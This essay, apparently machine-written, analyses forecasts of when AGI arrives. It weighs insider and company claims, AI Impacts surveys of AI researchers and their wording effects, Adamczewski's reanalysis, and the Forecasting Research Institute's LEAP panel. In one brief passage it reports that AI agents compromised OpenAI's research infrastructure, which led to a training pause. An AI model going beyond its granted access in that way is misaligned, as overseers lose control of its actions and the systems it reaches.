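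In November METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These findings are better evidence than a count of delegated tasks because they are based on results. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

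### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

The Navier–Stokes proof is a good reason to take insiders seriously. In early September, OpenAI's leaders knew of a model stronger than anything on sale that outside forecasters didn't know about. Insiders also know which research problems are beginning to be solved and how much computing power will come online next year. This knowledge is more useful for forecasting capability than economic change, because it doesn't make them experts on questions such as how fast hospitals will adopt AI.

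Huang and Brockman have equally plain interests, since Huang sells chips and Brockman was launching a product. Selection is a subtler problem, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join an AI company. The leaders of these companies can therefore be sincere and still be a biased sample. They also read the same papers and watch the same competitors, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

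A forecaster can allow for this by asking how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI exists. A chip seller would announce its arrival with a probability of 90% if it had arrived and 60% if it had not, so the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the forecaster's probability only to 27%. An independent examiner would report a pass with a probability of 50% if AGI had arrived and 5% if it had not, so that report multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 20% to 71%. Huang's March declaration suggests that he would be likely to announce AGI even if it had not arrived.

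By the same reasoning, admissions that hurt the company deserve more weight than boasts. OpenAI's September post disclosed that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, and that it had paused some training for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A report that the company's own security failed is much harder to dismiss as advertising than vague talk of danger, which can make a product sound powerful.

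### Adjudicating a claim of arrival

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for deciding whether a definition of AGI could support a public verdict. A judge rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria and explains each rating in writing. The procedure has no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose. A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change the rules.

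Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on an invented claim typical of 2023 to 2025, but it works equally well on Brockman's "I do think we're there". The third column below gives Aguilera Briones's ratings of OpenAI's charter definition, and the last column applies the same criteria to Brockman's statement.

| Criterion | Question | Charter | Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Could competent judges agree on the result of a test? | Partial | Low; he named no test |
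| Generality | Does it require breadth fixed in advance? | Partial | Low; he listed no abilities |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the system must act by itself? | Partial | Low; he didn't say |
| Reference standard | Which standard or group of people must the system match? | Partial | Low; each reader chooses |
| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable results over time? | Partial | Low; there is no rule |

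Brockman's verdict was also not independently checked. He set the standard and judged the model by it, speaking for the company that was launching it. The only outside body that might have checked a declaration of AGI had been dropped along with the Microsoft clause.

The low ratings mean that the statement can't be judged true or false until someone defines AGI, and the verdict then depends largely on the definition. Under the charter's wording, Brockman would need evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which nobody has collected. If AGI means learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, there is a strong case that Astra qualifies. A listener who agrees that "we're there" may therefore be accepting a claim that Brockman never made.

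Nobody has yet tested whether independent judges using the procedure would give the same ratings, and a precise definition of something unimportant can still get high ratings. Aguilera Briones designed the procedure for public verdicts and acknowledges that forecasters might weight the criteria differently, in favour of definitions tied to measurable trends.

The intern target does better than Brockman's statement on two criteria, since its definition mentions human direction and compares the system with a skilled researcher. It does badly on stability because OpenAI stated that definition in the same post that announced success. OpenAI still has time to avoid this problem with its automated AI researcher, which it now expects by March 2028. It could publish in advance which research projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may receive, and let outsiders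 judge the results.

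## Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of their questions

Claims about when "experts" expect AGI often come from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. From the answers, AI Impacts calculated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116. The two targets are too similar for anyone to sensibly believe both dates, and the 69-year gap shows how much a survey's result can depend on its wording.

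### How answers become a date

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. The group also paid respondents, to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied.

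The survey sent respondents at random to different versions of its questions. On human-level AI, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The format of the questions also varied at random:

- *Fixed probabilities*: half the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event.
- *Fixed years*: the other half gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

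Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so if two large groups give very different answers, the difference must come from the questions they were asked.

Each respondent's three answers are three points on a cumulative probability curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to each person's points. They then averaged the heights of the curves in each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

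A headline date of 2047 doesn't mean that half of all researchers expect HLMI by then. Suppose three respondents gave HLMI a 90%, 45% and 15% chance of arriving by 2047. The average would be 50%, so 2047 would be the headline date, even though none of the three reached 50% in that year and two thought HLMI would probably come later.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
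|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years before 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change is more trustworthy than the dates because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, so any distortion from it should affect both surveys. The 2023 survey drew on four more publications, but researchers from the new and old sources had similar opinions.

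Forecasts for nearer events moved much less. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the average date for these came forward by one year. Most of those dates were within about a decade, so they could not come forward as far.

A separate survey in 2019 shows that a stable average can mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same as the 2016 result. But among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, making their expected wait 11 years longer than it had been three years earlier.

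### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

By their definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It should not come much earlier either, because machines that could do every job could also do every task that anyone is paid to do. HLMI could come later only because it also covers unpaid tasks and requires the machines to exist, while FAOL requires only that they could be built. These differences would not plausibly delay HLMI by 69 years.

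The conflict is already there in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting or averaging. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answer to each question in the 2023 survey:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
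| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median researcher gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. If every job becomes automatable no later than every task, the FAOL figure should be at least as high as the HLMI figure. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned people to the questions at random, so the HLMI group would presumably have given much lower numbers if asked about FAOL.

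Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which has appeared in every survey since 2016. Besides the different definitions, they mention that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who feared a world war might give FAOL a lower probability.

The possibility of a disruption to science can't explain much of the gap at 20 years. The average answers, which are closer together than the medians, were 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. Even if a disruption ruled out full automation, respondents would need to think one was about 65% likely within 20 years to lower 35% to 12%, and few researchers can have thought that.

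The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult case in mind when they reached the question about all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question were not asked these questions first and may have pictured a typical task, although the definition covers every task.

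*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, argues that researchers were thinking far more clearly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than about full automation of labor (FAOL). It would take the HLMI date, 2047, as their real view and use the FAOL date, 2116, only for comparison with similarly worded surveys. Another part of the survey gives this some support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area of AI had happened since they began working in it. If that progress continued at the same pace, it would reach human level in 19 years for the median respondent, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

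But that calculation covers one area at a time. HLMI requires all of them, so its date depends on the slowest area, not a typical one. The FAOL answers may also be more trustworthy, because people who have just considered particular jobs may take "every" more seriously. If the HLMI group read "every task" as something like "most tasks", 2047 is their date for a weaker AI than the definition describes. That weaker AI might be closer to what most people mean by AGI, but the survey cannot establish that.

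AI researchers gave average dates of 2047 and 2116 in response to differently worded questions, so it is wrong to report either one simply as the date when they expect AGI. A forecaster who uses one of these dates needs to quote the wording behind it and mention the other.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question also changes the date, even when the definition stays the same. In the HLMI answers in the table above, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Researchers asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, though it should have been about 50% if the format made no difference. Their median reached 50% only when they were asked about 40 years, or 2063.

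One definition therefore has two median dates 20 years apart. Grace and colleagues still find a gap after fitting and averaging the curves. Their average curve reaches 50% after 17 years for people who named years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two groups' answers. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057.

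This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 that made the news. It doesn't cancel that change, because even the later of the two formats gave an earlier date in 2023 than the 2022 average for both formats combined, which was 37 years.

The same thing happens with much more ordinary milestones, such as Adamczewski's example of automating the job of retail salesperson. Respondents asked for the chance of automation by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

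One possible reason is that people take hints from the numbers in a question. Someone asked for the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening has to spread the probability over a definite period, which may make the event seem fairly near. Someone asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years can give three low numbers and say nothing about later years. Another possibility is that some people treat a 50% date as their best guess of the year and never check what it implies about earlier and later years.

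For FAOL the formats are harder to compare, because the fixed-years question stopped at 50 years, when the median chance was only 10%. People who named years gave a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. Across the four versions of the question, the median researcher's 50% date was 2043, 2063, 2093 and some time well after 2073.

Adamczewski mentions the view that such results make expert opinion "undefined or unstable", so a survey has no single belief to measure. That seems right for the exact year, but the results from the different versions still agree on some things. For example, none of them implies that the event is likely within ten years, and the median researcher who named years thought HLMI would very probably come within 50.

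### Adamczewski's combined curve

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with new open-source code and treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. Fewer people had answered about FAOL, so the reanalysis drew repeatedly from their answers until both wordings had equal weight. The result is a single curve for when machines could do all human tasks or jobs:

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
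|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's comparison puts the original FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

The argument for combining the wordings is practical. Readers will remember one number even if researchers publish two, and they can then choose the one they like. Grace and colleagues already average over one wording effect by combining the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers into a single headline figure. It is hard to see why they should average over that effect and not the other.

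However, the 2073 date depends on a weighting that nobody can justify from the data. If each answer had counted once, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the date would have been earlier. Averaging two conflicting answers also doesn't measure a belief better if one wording is misleading, so anyone who thinks the FAOL answers are meaningless should ignore the combined curve too. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement.

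Another choice is whether to average the respondents' probabilities or take the median. Here are five invented researchers' probabilities that FAOL will have arrived by an earlier and a later year:

| | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 0%, 1%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 32% | 5% |
| Later year | 5%, 70%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 74% | 95% |

Two confident optimists pull the mean far above the median in the earlier year, and one sceptic pulls it far below in the later year. A curve based on medians therefore looks more certain, because it starts lower, climbs faster and finishes higher. This is why Adamczewski's curve goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, whereas the original FAOL curve takes almost 800 years. A minority who thought FAOL very unlikely even by 2500 kept the mean below 80% until 2843.

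Opinion on FAOL was so divided that neither summary describes it well. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves were near 0% and many others were near 100%, so an average of about 50% may match almost nobody's view. Opinions on HLMI were also spread out but did not split into two camps.

Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is better than the mean. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

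Adamczewski also found errors in the curves that Grace and colleagues had fitted to individual respondents' answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. The method for choosing the closest curve made this worse, because it treated a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1).

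More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way. Adamczewski replaced them with more flexible curves that go through every point, and the combined result hardly changed. The poor fits therefore misrepresent some individual respondents but are not a reason to distrust the combined result. The question's wording and the choice of mean or median affect that result far more.

### What gets reported

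Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the pattern extends to the press. When the paper came out in a journal in October 2025, PYMNTS used the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

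There are innocent reasons to quote the HLMI date, since HLMI sounds more like AGI and Grace and colleagues put it first in their summary. But readers then see the date that is 69 years earlier. The headline was also two years out of date when it appeared, because the respondents had answered in 2023.

Grace and colleagues drew a narrow band around their average curve to show how much it might differ if they surveyed another sample of researchers. They say the band became narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. A casual reader could easily mistake the band for the range of expert opinion, which is much wider. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

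Adamczewski suggests that reporters replace the single median year with two points on the combined curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is better because a single year makes the experts sound much surer than they were. But it still hides the effects of question wording, which someone planning for an early arrival needs to know about. On the original HLMI curve, the 20% date was 2031 rather than 2048.

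### The people who did not answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If the rest had different expectations, the results could misrepresent the field. AI Impacts replies that this response rate is normal or better for such a large survey of specialists, and that a comparable recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

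The group also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date.

AI Impacts' best evidence against response bias concerns the risk of human extinction. Critics suspected that people worried about extinction had been more willing to respond, so the group looked separately at respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of very advanced AI. They gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is reassuring about the risk figures but doesn't test the dates, since someone can expect AGI soon without worrying about it.

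Even with a representative sample, the survey is better evidence of what the field believes than of what will happen. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political influences on AI. Specialists in image recognition, for example, have no special knowledge of when robots will do plumbing more cheaply than people.

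### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that expected dates moved earlier. On its website, the group calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) dates the survey to December 2024 and notes that AI progress on unsolved mathematics has already outpaced the survey's forecast. AI Impacts lists no later survey, so its newest answers are two years old. The respondents had not seen the coding agents that changed many forecasters' minds at the end of 2025, or the models of late 2026. Anyone who cites these surveys as current expert opinion should give their dates.

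### Other samples

Other surveys produce much earlier dates, partly because their respondents are different. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036.

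The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Like AI Impacts, they asked about feasibility, not adoption. Several respondents said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one would have subtracted one to three years if the question had covered only computer work.

This wording is close to that of FAOL, yet the median is 83 years earlier. Some of the difference must come from allowing machines to fail at up to a tenth of roles, since those might be the jobs that FAOL respondents found hardest to imagine automating. Some also comes from 28 months of rapid progress. Selection matters too, because people who think AGI is a century away are less likely to work on preventing its dangers and less likely to be invited to take the survey. The survey can't show how much each cause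 contributes, but it would be a mistake to present its median as the forecast of AI experts in general.

National-security specialists, a third profession with its own reasons for following AI, gave a similar date in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* project. The median respondent's best guess was AGI by 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. The similar date does not show that they reached it independently, since they may have read the same forecasts as the other groups.

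Academics tend to be more sceptical. For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, although people often cite the result as evidence that it is far away. A respondent who answered "unlikely" might still expect a new method within five years, or think that current methods need only a modest addition.

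The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. Companies had only recently begun to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. One respondent might have counted these models as a current approach and another as the new idea that was needed. As with HLMI, the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how people read the question.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than staff at leading AI companies that automated research would cause explosive progress. With so few people, the interviews are more useful for understanding researchers' reasons than for estimating how common each view is. But they suggest that the mix of academics and company staff in a survey could affect the dates it forecasts.

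In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and employees of Anthropic the same question at about the same time, so neither the wording nor the year can explain the difference in their answers. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

As with the heads of AI companies, the 91% could reflect inside knowledge or the selection of people who share a bias, and the survey results aren't enough to determine which.

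In the same survey, more than half of Anthropic's employees thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. This result is harder to interpret because, although the wording was the same for everyone, "work" meant programming for many of the employees and might mean nursing or driving for other people. The two groups should have given different answers even if they had held identical views about AI.

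## Repeated panels of experts, superforecasters and the public

The AI Impacts surveys show how researchers' average answer has changed, but they rarely show whether individual researchers changed their minds, because most respondents differ from one survey to the next. The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years.

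### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the people who took part in the first three surveys, or "waves":

- 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists
- 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament
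- 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies

For the expert group, the institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as often-cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank staff. Experts could also nominate others, and the institute asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against a panel of like-minded people.

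Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, or 7%, completed at least one wave. The other experts joined by routes such as nomination. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. The results hardly changed when the institute reweighted the groups to match their shares of the invitations. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that the institute recorded, so the panel would still be biased if sceptics declined more often than enthusiasts of the same age and profession.

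Each wave has five or six questions, with background data and written resolution criteria. Panellists give a forecast and explain it in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a wave, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation over the first three waves, which can show why they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, panellists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Some expected this soon because Anthropic had already judged its Mythos model too risky for general release. Others expected it later because they thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

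The institute also pays prizes for accuracy and chooses scoring rules that reward honesty. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A panellist who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of

> 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

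Exaggerating to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30. But as on Metaculus, a forecaster who gives a careless date for AGI faces no penalty for decades. The institute plans to study whether people who do well on short-range questions hold different views about the long run. Even if they do, someone who is good at predicting next year's electricity use may not be good at predicting AGI.

In the first wave and again nine months later, panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in who answered cannot explain the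 shifts.

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. This casts some doubt on the idea that company staff expect faster progress than academics. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which may be too few to show whether staff at the leading companies differ from the other groups.

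### The AGI question of spring 2026

The institute asked for AGI dates in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

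- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is more careful than most. It compares AI with the professionals of 2025, so the standard does not rise as people start working with AI. It also applies the 90% threshold to each occupation separately, which avoids the question of what "most" work means. The human standard is well above the performance of a typical worker, but the definition leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than a human. A system that did a $100 job for $400 would meet the cost condition, although few employers would buy it.

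The strictest requirement in the LEAP criteria is that a system meet the threshold in "every" desk occupation. A system that met it in 199 occupations but did only 85% of a psychotherapist's tasks better than a leading psychotherapist would not count as AGI. Unlike the AI Impacts definition, the LEAP criteria make no exception for work where being human is an advantage. They also don't specify how reliable the system must be or how much human help it may receive.

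A footnote to the institute's post defines the target differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but a system might fail in a whole occupation and still beat people on "the vast majority" of tasks. The dates presumably refer to the two detailed conditions, which the institute presents as its definition.

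The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047. In the first three waves, superforecasters had generally expected slightly less progress than the experts.

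The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. In the first three waves, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement among experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of AGI, the full range of expert opinion is considerably wider than 26 years.

The institute has since reported on two more waves, but neither report gives a new date for AGI. The ninth wave was about risks and the tenth, which ended on 7 July, was about benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the tenth wave's results. The institute's AGI dates therefore predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026.

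The tenth wave asked panellists to suppose that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Under that assumption, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Both figures are far below the 30% growth that some forecasters use to define transformative AI. Most of the panel evidently does not think that AI with these abilities would soon bring explosive growth, so it would be wrong to treat the panel's AGI date as a forecast of when such growth will begin.

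### Why 2050 is not the median date

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80%. The year 2050 is the median only among futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. To get the probability that this happens by a given year, a reader has to multiply the conditional probability by 0.8:

| By | Probability, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
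| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert's overall probability that the panel will have agreed by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between the conditional probabilities reported for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). A straight line between those two points puts the median date at about 2057.

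This date is approximate, and not only because the true curve may not be straight. The 80% and the conditional dates are medians of separate answers, and multiplying medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Take three invented panellists:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
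| Panellist B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panellist C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The product of the two medians is 40%, but the median panellist's overall probability is 20%. This error disappears if the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems fairly likely. The institute could remove the uncertainty by combining each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

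The AI Impacts curves include the possibility that the event never happens, so the comparable LEAP date is the corrected one, 2057. That is ten years later than the AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task and 59 years earlier than its date for machines that can do every job. It is also 24 years later than the 2033 date that Metaculus forecasters gave for their strong AGI question in June 2026.

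Other LEAP results are easy to misread in the same way. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. The overall probability by 2035 is therefore about 31%, so it would be wrong to report that experts expect an AI disaster by then.

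### Settlement by panel opinion

Under the LEAP question, AGI arrives when more than half the panel agrees that it has. The Metaculus questions can stay open because nobody tests an AI on an old Atari game. The LEAP question avoids this problem because experts can weigh whatever evidence exists, although no one is likely to compare a system with leading professionals in every desk occupation.

But panellists are then forecasting what a future panel will believe. A majority might not agree until years after AGI exists, because the evidence takes time to accumulate, or might agree too early in the excitement over a new model. A single majority is enough to settle the question, so the risk of a false declaration could build up over repeated votes. If the panel voted every year and had a 2% chance each time of wrongly declaring AGI, the chance of at least one false declaration in twenty years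 would be 33%, assuming the votes were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same people would look at much the same evidence each time.

It is also unclear who will vote. The institute has committed to running the panel for at least three years, and its members average about 40 years old. By 2057 most of them will have retired. Their successors will have to judge AI against how well professionals performed in 2025, and some will be too young to remember that year.

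Settlement by opinion had already caused an error in the institute's first report. The first wave described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- *Slow progress*: AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours.
- *Moderate progress*: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write a publishable novel.
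- *Rapid progress*: AI can outperform every freelance programmer, write a prize-worthy novel and run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The report then presented the predicted share of votes as a probability, stating that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of a world that most resembled the rapid scenario.

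One panellist might be sure that 23% of experts will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every expert chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that none do. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set it out in detail. The report had confused three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that the panel will choose "rapid", and the share of panellists who will choose it. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really was rapid and 20% of the time if it was not. The probability that the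 panel chooses "rapid" is then

> 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

The same reasoning applies to the share. Suppose a panellist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If this panellist predicts an average share of 23%, the implied probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. The published figure could therefore be far from what experts believed, but it may not be, because many of them probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted doing so. The question included more than two pages of scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were meant to predict.

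The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote by the panel gives the institute something it can score. It also argued that asking what colleagues will say separates a stubborn person's own view from their forecast of the group. The institute added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the other results.

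Those are good reasons to include a question about the vote, but not to rely on it alone. It would be better to do as titotal suggests and ask panellists directly how likely rapid progress is, then add a question about the vote that the institute can score. The correction fixes the wording but cannot establish what each panellist meant, so it would be a mistake to cite the 23% as the experts' probability of AGI-like progress by 2030.

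Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects less has no accurate option and may choose "slow" only because it is closest. The objection is still reasonable for robots but weaker for software, since by 2026 AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person a week.

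The spring 2026 AGI question avoids the original mistake because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. The result is still a probability about the panel's verdict, which is close to the probability of AGI itself only if future panellists recognise AGI promptly and don't declare it too soon.

### What the public expects

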